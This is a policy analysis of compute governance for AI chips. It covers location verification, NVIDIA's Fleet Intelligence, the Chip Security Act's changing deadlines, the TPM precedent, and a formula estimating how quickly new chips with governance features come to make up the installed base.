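In *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen asked whether location verification would be worth having. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner, who interviewed Feldgoise, lists the candidates: inspectors could visit, owners could mail chips in for inspection or show them on video, companies could use inventory software, or a system could locate chips by GPS, by the networks they connect to, or by signal delay. Only visits and signal delay met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

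The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of signal delay and physical inspections. In every scenario, signal delay detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. This strongly supports using signal delay to generate leads, although the result depends on the range of assumptions the researchers used. They still want some inspections to follow up on suspicious readings.

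CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds higher than the IAPS figure of under $1 million. The two may not conflict, because the IAPS figure is for a software solution, whereas a full enforcement system also needs records of where each chip should be and staff to follow up alerts. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, has extremely constrained resources.

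CSET recommends starting with a flexible rule that lets each responsible company choose its own method. After a testing period, BIS could require the best method or leave the choice open. CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. An AI chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and if each kept its own records, a chip could go missing from the records when it changed hands. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, so that no company had to report on its own customers.

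CSET supports location verification with reservations. It expects the method to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Location verification, the fastest retrofit available, is therefore useful to investigators, but officials should not treat it as proof that no chips have gone missing.

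### Fleet Intelligence, from an option to a requirement

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the best available test of how quickly a retrofit can move from announcement to use. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an optional service, and its location feature could show which country a chip was in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Customers install a program on their own servers. TechSpot reported that it sends data to an online dashboard, where customers can view their whole fleet, a single site or one server. Most of the data concerns faults and energy use, so customers had their own reason to install the program. Converge Digest names Lambda and IREN, which rent out AI chips, among the first users.

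NVIDIA then began to pressure cloud providers to accept monitoring. Providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The announcement of 30 November 2026 went further, requiring non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 1 December 2026). The tool is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), so its price should not slow adoption.

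The optional tool became an announced requirement in about a year, much faster than a chip project, and without new silicon or an act of Congress. But that year doesn't include the time neoclouds will need to comply, and Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not said what happens to a company that refuses.

The tool does not support NVIDIA chips older than Hopper, such as the A100, or chips from other designers. It offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to NVIDIA, a pass confirms that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product and that nobody has altered its firmware or configuration.

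A passed attestation check does not by itself show where a chip is, because a genuine chip with unaltered firmware could be anywhere. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. According to Newsroom America, NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the system could indicate a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

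Fleet Intelligence also can't show what a chip is computing or who is renting it. The rental gap is serious because a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without moving them, and the US Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on 16 November. The tool can't limit what a chip does either, because its program reads data but doesn't change the server's settings. It provides part of location verification and none of the other three kinds of governance feature.

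The set-up of NVIDIA's program also differs from the one CSET recommends. The customer manages the program, and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, runs the service that receives the data. A smuggler who never installs the program sends no data, and officials would notice this only if someone kept a list of the chips that should be reporting. NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which could catch some of these smugglers.

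### Do retrofits remove the lead-time problem?

If owners cooperate, a government could probably get the approximate location of recent NVIDIA chips within a year or two. Most of the remaining delay would come from legislation, staffing and getting owners to install the software. The argument that governments can wait until they need a feature is reasonable in this case.

The case for retrofitting is much weaker when a feature needs circuits the chips do not have. Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell chips because their designers had already included the necessary logic. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024, so if it took about three years to develop, the designers probably settled that logic in 2021 or soon after. The software that relies on it arrived in December 2025, more than four years later on that estimate, and most of that time passed before anyone proposed making the tool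 compulsory. Hopper chips can also attest themselves, for confidential computing, but Fleet Intelligence does not attest them, so having some of the right circuits does not guarantee a retrofit.

Retrofits also depend on owners to install them on every old chip, whereas buyers of new chips get the feature whether they want it or not once a mandate takes effect. Suppose 60% of AI compute runs on chips that can support a firmware feature, and the owners of 80% of that compute install it. Coverage is then 48%, even if the firmware took only six months to write. The owners who refuse are likely to include those a regulator worries about most.

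The type of retrofit needed also depends on how far a chip's owner would go to cheat. Software and firmware may be enough when owners have little reason to cheat, and adding inspections can make them sufficient for owners who would cheat only in secret. Against a state willing to break open its chips without hiding it, a retrofit would need an enclosure that can disable the chip. Engineers would still have to finish the research, manufacture an enclosure for every chip and fit it with the state's permission before the state turned hostile.

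## How long a legal requirement takes, and what it can require first

NVIDIA was able to demand location software from its overseas customers without an act of Congress. But it can't make AMD or Google do the same, and a company that adds an unwelcome feature on its own may lose buyers to one that doesn't. Getting a feature onto every leading chip probably requires a law, and passing one can take longer than writing the firmware.

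Legislators can demand four different things, each with its own deadline and its own opponents:

- **Research.** An agency studies which features would work and reports by a set date. This can start the day the law passes. The main objection comes from people who think a study is a way to put off a decision.
- **Installation.** New chips have to contain the feature, whether or not anyone uses it. Chip designers bear most of the cost, and the deadline has to allow for a chip project if the feature needs new circuits.
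- **Activation.** Someone turns the feature on. This could take weeks if the servers and staff are ready. Chip owners and foreign governments have the most reason to resist, because their chips may then depend on someone else's permission.
- **Reporting.** Companies pass readings or suspicions to officials. Customers worry about confidentiality, and some countries restrict sending data abroad.

A law that puts all four under one short deadline can only demand features that already exist.

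### What the Chip Security Act first asked for

The *Chip Security Act*, proposed by Representative Bill Huizenga (2025), is the closest the United States has come to such a law. It aims to catch smuggling, so it mainly concerns where chips are rather than what they compute. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every export-controlled AI chip before it goes abroad. Within the same 180 days, export licence holders would have to start reporting credible signs that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Senator Tom Cotton's companion bill set the same deadline, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

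Six months might be enough to change firmware but is far too short to add new circuits. The bill allowed for this by requiring only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so Commerce would have to rely on techniques that already existed.

For more ambitious features, the bill gave Commerce a year to study ways to prevent tampering, verify a chip's workload, and change how illegally acquired chips work. The last two are close to verified workload reports and off-switches. If Commerce found any of these methods appropriate, it had to require them within another two years, so a workload meter could have become compulsory three years after enactment.

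### What the committee approved in March 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). By then the bill's sponsors had made large concessions, many of which already appear in a July 2025 working draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman compares the old and new deadlines in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened them. Huizenga credited "industry feedback" among other help in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

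Three months after the vote, Huizenga (2026) offered a revised version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. The table compares the three texts. Times run from enactment unless otherwise noted.

| Demand on Commerce | May 2025 bill | March 2026 substitute | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, after a report to Congress at 210 days and a draft rule at 270 |
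| Require reports of suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, but optional |
| Study stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Within 2 years of the study, if appropriate | Within 2 years of the study, but optional | Within 2 years of the study, but optional |

The biggest change is to what counts as a basic mechanism. The 2025 bill required location verification. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce can also accept periodic inspections of the buyer's site, or a statement from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. An exporter could comply without adding anything to a chip. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knows the date could move chips back to the site beforehand.

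The June text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This clause does not forbid Commerce from requiring either one. The list of methods to study no longer includes workload verification, although Commerce could still study it as "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use.

The June text also covers a narrower range of chips. The 2025 bill covered everything under certain export-control codes, which include advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The June text keeps a similar list of codes but limits it to products designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. A powerful gaming card would probably fall outside the act even if someone used it for AI.

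Both texts apply when a chip leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes hands within a foreign country. Neither orders owners to retrofit chips that stay where they are. Suppose a company in Singapore bought H100s in 2024. The basic requirement does not apply while the company keeps them there. If it sells them to a Malaysian company in 2028, they first need an approved mechanism, which could be an inspection. Both texts also let Commerce record where exported chips are and who uses them. That power is not limited to future exports, so it might cover chips already abroad.

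The act exempts chips inside the United States, and the June text makes this explicit. Because the United States hosts more AI compute than any other country, the act alone would leave a large part of the world's AI compute without a governance feature.

### When stronger features could become compulsory

If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by the end of 2027 and the first study of stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028. Commerce would then have until the end of 2030, four years after enactment, to require any stronger mechanisms.

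Even so, the last two years are too short for a feature that needs new circuits. In the illustrative schedule for a company that launches a chip every year, the first sale comes 32 to 44 months after the specification is settled. If the study settled it in December 2028, the first sale would come between August 2031 and August 2032, 8 to 20 months after Commerce's deadline. To meet the deadline, Commerce would have to publish the specification well before its study was due, or choose a feature that designers had already built.

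Commerce must also repeat the study every year for three more years. Each study might open another two-year window, and the last would end in December 2033. But the later texts say that Commerce "may" require stronger mechanisms, where the 2025 bill said "shall", so a future Commerce Secretary who did not want tamper-resistant chips could decline to require them even after all four studies.

### The annual defence bill

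The Chip Security Act still had to become law after the committee vote, and its sponsors looked to attach it to a bill that was sure to pass. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, every year for more than half a century. Huizenga had also drafted the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the previous year's version, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but it did not become law. A proposal that misses one year's defence bill has to wait a year for the next.

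The act's prospects improved in July 2026. Senate leaders planned to include it in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The amendment would also include two related bills, one restricting sales of leading chips to China and the other sales of the machines that make them. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

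On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add all three bills to the final defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so the act was very likely to pass. As of 4 December it was not yet law, and its final deadlines were unknown because Congress had not released the final text.

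By then, almost 19 months had passed since the sponsors introduced the act. If it passes in December 2026 with a one-year deadline, the basic requirement could take effect about 31 months after the first bill. Firmware for location verification might take engineers only a few months, so legislation and rule-making would account for most of the delay. New silicon would add several years of engineering to that delay, unless companies started before the law passed.

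Those 31 months are for a popular measure. Both parties supported the act, and the committee backed it unanimously. It mainly targeted smuggling to a rival country and did not cover domestic chips. A mandate for meters on all American chips would directly affect the largest American companies and might take much longer. But a serious AI accident could persuade Congress to act in weeks.

### The dispute over feasibility

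The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates untested and possibly infeasible in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). The association's president, John Neuffer, said on 3 March that its members opposed smuggling but could not support blanket mandates for such "on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that rushing mandates into law could damage trust in American chips.

The term "on-chip" fits the 2025 bill, which required location verification on every exported chip. It fits the committee's text of 26 March much less well, because the mechanisms that text accepted included inspections, and companies have long inspected warehouses. The objection still has some force if Commerce chooses the ping-based method, because nobody has yet run it on every exported chip from every designer, and a data centre that deliberately stays off the internet cannot answer a ping from outside.

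In an interview with MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America, they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster did not ask why the company wasn't already using such tools voluntarily. This is the recollection of a politician who co-sponsored the bill, so it is fairly weak evidence by itself.

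NVIDIA's own conduct is better evidence. Less than three weeks after the interview, it announced that many overseas customers would have to use Fleet Intelligence. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company had deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A company that requires its customers to use location software can't easily argue that the basic idea is infeasible. But this evidence covers only recent NVIDIA chips whose owners cooperate, and other members of the association may have further to go. Senator Tom Cotton's office acknowledged in a letter that "no tool is foolproof", and a determined smuggler will probably look for ways round this one.

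The disagreement about trust is harder to settle because both sides are predicting how foreign customers will react to a rule that doesn't exist yet. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look more government-controlled. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies took the opposite view in a letter to congressional leaders. They expected better verification to speed up export approvals and increase sales.

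The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if the department's other powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips outside the act. Commerce would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before a waiver. Because the department would have to assess foreign competitors every year, a chipmaker that failed to persuade Congress could raise its objections again with Commerce at each assessment.

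### Installing a feature before deciding to use it

A governance feature takes a long time to install but can be activated quickly, so a government could require it in new chips now and decide later whether to use it.

Suppose Congress specifies a meter in January 2027 and requires new chips to include it, switched off. If a chip project takes three years, the first chips with meters go on sale in January 2030. If a crisis came in January 2033, three years' worth of chips would already have meters, and officials could switch them on and have readings within weeks. If Congress had waited for the crisis to specify the meter, the first chips with meters would go on sale in January 2036.

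Waiting also has advantages. By 2033 engineers would know much more about attacks on meters, and Congress would know what it wanted to measure. A meter designed in 2027 might count the wrong thing. Early installation therefore makes most sense for general functions that many rules would need, such as a secure key and a trustworthy counter, with the details left to firmware.

The Chip Security Act sets one deadline for both installing and using location verification, because the feature is useful only when someone is checking locations. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. Such a bill could require chips to include the licensing circuits years before it required the licences.

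### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, spread through personal computers before anyone made it essential. It is a small secure processor that stores secret keys and records which software a computer ran when it started. It can be a separate chip or a function of the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, published the version 2.0 specification in 2014.

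From 28 July 2016, Microsoft's hardware rules for Windows 10 required new PC models to ship with a TPM 2.0 turned on. Manufacturers could keep selling older models that did not meet this rule until they made a major change to the hardware. Windows 10 used the module for functions such as disk encryption but ran well on older machines without it.

In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0, and it released the system on 5 October, just over five years after the hardware rule took effect. By then Microsoft could say that most PCs from the previous five years were capable of running TPM 2.0. Some of them had it switched off, especially machines that people had built themselves. Owners could turn it on quickly through a start-up menu, but they had to do it themselves.

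Older machines kept working, but those without TPM 2.0 could not officially upgrade to Windows 11. Neither could many that had TPM 2.0 but whose processors were too old. Some owners used workarounds, including one that Microsoft documented for machines with an older TPM, with a warning that they might not receive updates. Most could stay on Windows 10. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, but offered extra security updates to people still using it.

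It therefore took about seven years to go from a published specification to a rule that depended on it, and another four before Microsoft withdrew ordinary support from the system that worked without it. Microsoft had unusual advantages. Most PC makers needed its software, so it could set one rule for the whole industry. The module was also cheap and protected the computer's owner. A government has less control over chips that foreign companies design, and a meter that reports to a regulator benefits its owner very little.

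To copy Microsoft's approach, a government would also need an equivalent of Windows 11, a benefit that owners of older chips could not get without the feature. Faster export approval is one candidate. Under the June text, Commerce is to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms should face more flexible export controls, and to develop incentives for companies to adopt them. Neither would do much to persuade owners who already have all the chips they need.

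### The objection to dormant features

People who buy a chip with a dormant feature can't know who will use it later, or for what. When the first TPMs appeared in the early 2000s, critics such as the security engineer Ross Anderson and the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman warned that companies could use them to control what people ran on their own computers. The worst of those fears did not come true, but other companies later found new uses for TPMs. In 2021 Riot Games began to require TPM 2.0 for its shooting game *Valorant* on Windows 11, which someone who bought a PC in 2017 could hardly have expected. The requirement was meant to make it harder for banned cheaters to return.

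Abuse of a feature on AI chips could be far more serious. A government could collect a meter's readings for a treaty and pass them to its own companies. It could also use an off-switch meant for dangerous training runs to put pressure on another country in a trade dispute, and might stop chips that are running a hospital's software.

A dormant feature can also be a security hole. Its circuits and firmware are in the chip even if nobody uses them, and faults may go unnoticed because nobody is looking for them. In 2017 researchers found that TPMs made by the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years, which sometimes let an attacker work out the secret key from the public one. Computer makers had to issue firmware updates. A similar flaw in an AI chip's meter might let an owner forge readings, and one in an off-switch might let a criminal hold a data centre to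 ransom.

Supporters reply that the rules for a feature can be open, limited and under joint control. Openness means publishing the design, as flexHEG's designers propose. More people could then have looked for a flaw like Infineon's, though they might still have missed it. Buyers would still need a way to check that their chips matched the published design.

Limits on what a chip's governance features can do may be legal or physical. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches is a legal limit, and a later Congress could repeal it. A physical limit is stronger. If a meter has no connection to the circuits that run the chip, no law or stolen key can make it stop the chip. This is a good reason to treat meters and off-switches separately, since a country might accept a sealed meter on its chips but refuse anything that could shut them down. Firm limits also make a feature harder to adapt.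 FlexHEG's regular updates would avoid that problem, but a suspicious buyer could see them as a way to add restrictions later.

Joint control would prevent any government from activating the feature alone. For example, the chip could accept an activation order only if the United States, China and a neutral body had all signed it. Each could then block abuse by the others, but could also block activation in a real emergency. Requiring two signatures out of three would reduce that risk, but would let two parties act against the third.

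Governments that want joint control also have to arrange it early. If the keys are fixed in the circuits, as in Petrie's off-switches, governments could decide later whether to activate the feature, but they would have to agree before tape-out on who makes that decision.

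## How fast new chips come to make up most of the installed base

When the first chips with a meter go on sale, almost all the world's AI compute still runs on chips without one. Coverage then rises as newer chips replace older ones. Here, "new chips" means those made after every chip on sale has a meter. Some chips will fall outside any mandate, and the calculations here leave them out.

New chips come to make up more of the installed base as supply grows and as owners retire old chips. Suppose the installed base is 100 units of AI compute. If owners keep all of it and buy another 100 units, half of the total is new. If they instead scrap 50 units and buy 50, half is also new, but only 50 units of old compute are still running, compared with 100 in the first case.

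### A formula for turnover

All the compute in use is either old or new, so:

new share = 1 − (surviving old compute ÷ total compute)

NVIDIA's Hopper generation came to make up most of the company's installed computing power mainly because the total grew. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of all NVIDIA's AI chips in use each quarter. In early 2023, the chips older than Hopper could perform about 9.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which was 97% of the total. By the end of 2024, their computing power had fallen only about 4%, to about 9.0 × 10<sup>20</sup>, but the total had grown to 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The older chips' share was therefore 23%, and Hopper's was 77%.

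To forecast turnover, assume that yearly supply grows by the same factor, g, every year, both before and after the feature arrives, and that every chip lasts exactly L years. The share of new compute after T years then follows in four steps:

1. If supply is S per year when the feature arrives, it is S × g<sup>t</sup> per year t years later.
2. Adding up everything made since the feature arrived gives the new compute, S × (g<sup>T</sup> − 1) ÷ ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm.
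3. The installed base is everything made in the last L years, which is S × (g<sup>T</sup> − g<sup>T−L</sup>) ÷ ln g.
4. Dividing the new compute by the installed base, and then dividing top and bottom by g<sup>T</sup>, gives:

new share = (1 − g<sup>−T</sup>) ÷ (1 − g<sup>−L</sup>)

If supply is flat, each year's chips make up an equal part of the base, and the share is T ÷ L. Both formulas apply until T reaches L, when the last old chip retires.

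The table uses an illustrative life of six years.

| Yearly growth in supply | Time to 50% new | Time to 90% new | New share after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 2.5 years | 98% |
| 2 times | 12 months | 3.1 years | 95% |
| 1.6 times | 1.4 years | 4.0 years | 90% |
| 1.3 times | 1.9 years | 4.8 years | 82% |
| None | 3 years | 5.4 years | 67% |

When total compute grows quickly, new chips reach 50% of it in almost the same time as it takes to double. Few old chips have retired by then, so about half of the doubled total is new. Each further doubling halves the old chips' share, to 25%, then 12.5%, then about 6%, so new chips take more than three times as long to reach 90% as to reach 50%.

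Hopper provides a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. At that rate, the formula gives new chips a 57% share after one year and 77% after 21 months. Counting from early 2023, Hopper's actual shares were 49% and 77%. The exact match at 21 months is partly luck, because growth was slower than average in the first year and faster afterwards.

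Hopper also had a slow start because NVIDIA was still selling the previous generation, Ampere. Ampere chips made up roughly 30% of the AI compute NVIDIA sold in the first quarter of 2023 and under 2% in the last, based on Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates. The next change was also quick. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* notes that Blackwell largely displaced the H100 and H200 in 2025. The formula should count time from when old designs leave the market, which may be some months after the first sale of a chip with the feature. Installation adds a further delay, which Epoch AI assumes is about three months.

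### How fast supply is growing

The first row of the table is close to the current pace. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

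Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which supports such fast turnover without relying on the formula. If no chips had been retired, two-thirds of the compute in use at the end of that year would have been less than a year old. Any retirements would make that share higher.

But the relevant growth rate is the one after the feature arrives. If a meter needs new circuits and its specification is settled in 2027, it might not go on sale until 2030 or later. Petrie and Aarne doubt that exponential growth in compute can continue past 2030, because AI chips would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. If they are right, the lower rows of the table may be a better guide for that meter than the first row.

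A sudden stop in growth would delay 90% coverage much more than 50% coverage. Suppose supply grows 2.5 times a year until the meter arrives and then stays flat. Half of AI compute would have meters after about 13 months, not much later than if growth had continued, because the old base equals only about 13 months of supply at the new level. But 90% coverage would take 5.2 years instead of 2.5, because new supply would no longer grow fast enough to make the old chips a small share of the total, and governments would have to wait for most of them to be retired.

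### Which capacity to count

Turnover also depends on how one measures AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI acknowledges that this measure is imperfect because chips may not perform as well in practice as their specifications suggest.

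Turnover looks slower when measured by number of chips than by computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s without meters and 500 TPUv7s with them. A third of its chips have meters, but those chips supply 53% of its compute. The gap between the two measures can also widen quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of those shipments doubled.

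Turnover looks even faster when measured by capacity to run AI agents. An agent working on a long task must keep a lot of text in memory, so a chip's memory and its links to other chips can matter as much as its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index, published in November 2026, that accounts for all three. By that index, the world's capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. If no chips were retired, those added during the year would provide 78% of the agent capacity, compared with 62% of the 8-bit computing power.

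The right measure depends on what a government wants to control. For a treaty that limits the size of training runs, governments should count operations, since the treaty's limits would probably be in operations too. For a treaty that limits how many agents a country can run at once, they should count agent capacity, and could rely on new chips sooner. If a government doesn't yet know which measure it will need, operations are the safer choice because they give the longer wait.

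### How long chips stay in service

Estimates of the life of a data-centre GPU range from three years to more than nine, mainly because researchers have observed different failure rates. Epoch AI cites two of these rates in its estimate of the total installed base of NVIDIA chips. One study followed 18,688 older NVIDIA chips for six years and found that each failed about once every 2.9 years. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or about one per chip every nine years. Not all of these failures destroyed the chip, so lifetimes could be longer. Epoch AI assumed an average life of five years.

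Owners may also retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that this becomes likely when a data centre's power is limited. New generations arrive every 12 to 18 months and perform more computation per watt, so a new chip could earn several times as much from the electricity an old one uses. Once an H100 costs more to power and cool than it earns, it is worth almost nothing, whatever its value in the company's accounts.

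Chips stop training leading models before they leave service. Epoch AI judged that the A100 and Google's TPU v4 were probably done training leading models, because none had been trained on them in more than seven months. These chips can still run finished models or train smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks many AI chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

At the current growth rate, this uncertainty about lifetimes hardly affects turnover. With supply growing 2.5-fold a year, reaching 90% coverage takes 2.0 years if chips last three years and 2.5 years if they last nine. With flat supply, it takes 2.7 and 8.1 years respectively. A government therefore needs a good estimate of chip lifetimes mainly if it expects growth to end.

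### When a four-year wait is realistic

In its 2024 estimate, CNAS allowed four years for wide deployment after the feature had been developed. At the current growth rate, new chips would supply 98% of AI compute after four years, far more than most definitions of "wide" would require. They would supply 90% if supply grew about 1.6-fold a year, and only 67% if supply stayed flat. If "wide" means just half, deployment would take four years only if supply shrank by about a fifth each year, or if supply was flat and chips lasted eight years.

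So four years was a cautious figure for a period of fast growth, but it would be reasonable for a feature that arrives after growth has slowed. The figure may also include delays other than turnover, such as getting owners to use the feature. Epoch AI found that new number formats, which let chips calculate faster by storing numbers in fewer bits, took three to four years to become widespread in past cycles.

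Petrie and Aarne's similar range of 2.7 to 3.9 years is for when older chips stop being useful for developing leading models, not for when new chips make up most of the installed base. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the six-year formula implies that new chips would already supply 92% to 98% of all AI compute by then. Petrie and Aarne warn that their range would lengthen if growth slowed.

Epoch AI notes that an older generation of NVIDIA chips tends to supply less than half of the total about four years after its own launch, not four years after its replacement's. Ampere appeared in Epoch AI's data in the second quarter of 2020 and fell below half in the first quarter of 2024. By then Hopper, which had entered the data only a year earlier, already supplied 49%.

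### A test on cars

The formula should also work for products that last a long time and whose numbers grow slowly, such as American cars, which are well documented. In *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that studies insurance data, combines records of which models have each feature with vehicle registrations. It then forecasts when 95% of registered vehicles will have the feature.

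The United States has required electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, on all new light vehicles since September 2011. The institute expects it to be available on 95% of registered vehicles in 2034, about 23 years later. Rear cameras have been required since May 2018, and the institute forecasts that they will reach 95% in 2040, about 22 years later. Automatic emergency braking spread through a voluntary agreement, in which twenty carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their vehicles by September 2022. The institute forecasts that it will reach 95% in 2045.

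New car registrations grow by only 0.7% a year on average, so turnover depends almost entirely on how long cars last. If every car lasted 24 years, the formula would give 95% coverage after 22.7 years, close to the forecasts for stability control and rear cameras. This match is weak support for the formula, because the 24-year lifespan was chosen to fit. The formula does show how much growth matters, since coverage would reach 95% after 3.3 years if car sales grew 2.5-fold each year.

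The formula is less accurate for the years in between. With a 24-year life, it gives 44% coverage for rear cameras in 2028, ten years after the mandate, whereas the institute forecasts 76%. Carmakers had started fitting cameras long before they had to, because drivers wanted them. By the 2011 model year, cameras were standard on 10% of models and optional on another 53%. Chips probably won't get meters that report to a regulator so far ahead of a mandate.

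Real cars also vary in how long they last. The institute's data include vehicles up to 40 years old, and in its forecasts a feature's spread slows sharply as it nears 95% of registered vehicles. It says no feature has yet reached every registered vehicle, and that some owners may keep old cars permanently as collectables.

Some chips could similarly last much longer than average. If every chip had the same chance of retiring each year, whatever its age, and the average life were still six years, 90% coverage with flat supply would take 13.8 years instead of 5.4, because some old chips would last for decades. If supply grew 2.5 times a year, it would take 2.1 years, slightly less than in the table, because some old chips would retire early and new ones would soon outnumber those that remained. Assuming a fixed lifetime is therefore fairly safe while supply is growing fast, but could be badly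 wrong if supply stops growing.

### How a chip shortage changes turnover

A shortage gives owners a reason to keep old chips, because it can raise the rent they charge for them. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. Meta said it would extend the planned life of some older data centres because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough to meet demand.

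Supply can still grow quickly during a shortage. CNAS estimated that AI compute production was growing more than threefold a year, but demand was growing even faster. When supply grows quickly, keeping old chips longer barely delays turnover. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, extending the life of old chips from six years to eight adds less than two weeks to the time new chips take to reach 90% of the installed base.

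The delay is much longer if the shortage also stops supply from growing, and CNAS explains how it could. AI companies used to get more chips by outbidding phone makers and others for time in existing factories, but AI now takes up so much of that capacity that less is left to buy. A new factory for advanced chips takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Memory is scarce too, and the head of SK Hynix, one of the three main memory makers, has said the shortage could last until 2030. Epoch AI also thinks a compute crunch is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for the long tasks that AI agents perform.

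In the case where growth of 2.5 times a year stops on the day the meter arrives, 90% coverage takes 5.2 years if chips last six years. If the shortage leads owners to keep their chips for eight years, it takes 6.7 years. Half coverage takes about 13 months in either case, because hardly any of the old chips would have been retired by then.

A shortage of manufacturing capacity can also speed up turnover, because making fewer old chips frees capacity for new ones. In March 2026, when uncertainty over export rules held up sales of the H200 to China, NVIDIA moved some of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its newest generation, Vera Rubin.

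A shortage of electricity has a different effect from a shortage of chips. CNAS says power was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, before chips became the tighter limit. When power is scarce but new chips are available, the Princeton argument applies, and owners have good reason to replace old chips early. If a data centre switches half of its power from old chips to new ones that do three times as much work per watt, the new chips will supply 75% of its compute with no increase in the site's electricity use.

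Those old chips stay in the installed base if someone else runs them. Epoch AI estimated that if owners typically sell their chips after three years, second-hand chips would supply less than a twelfth of the total computing power of NVIDIA chips, because the total grows so much in the meantime. That fraction would be larger if growth slowed, and someone would be more likely to buy a discarded H100 during a chip shortage.

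## What counts as covering most of the world's AI compute

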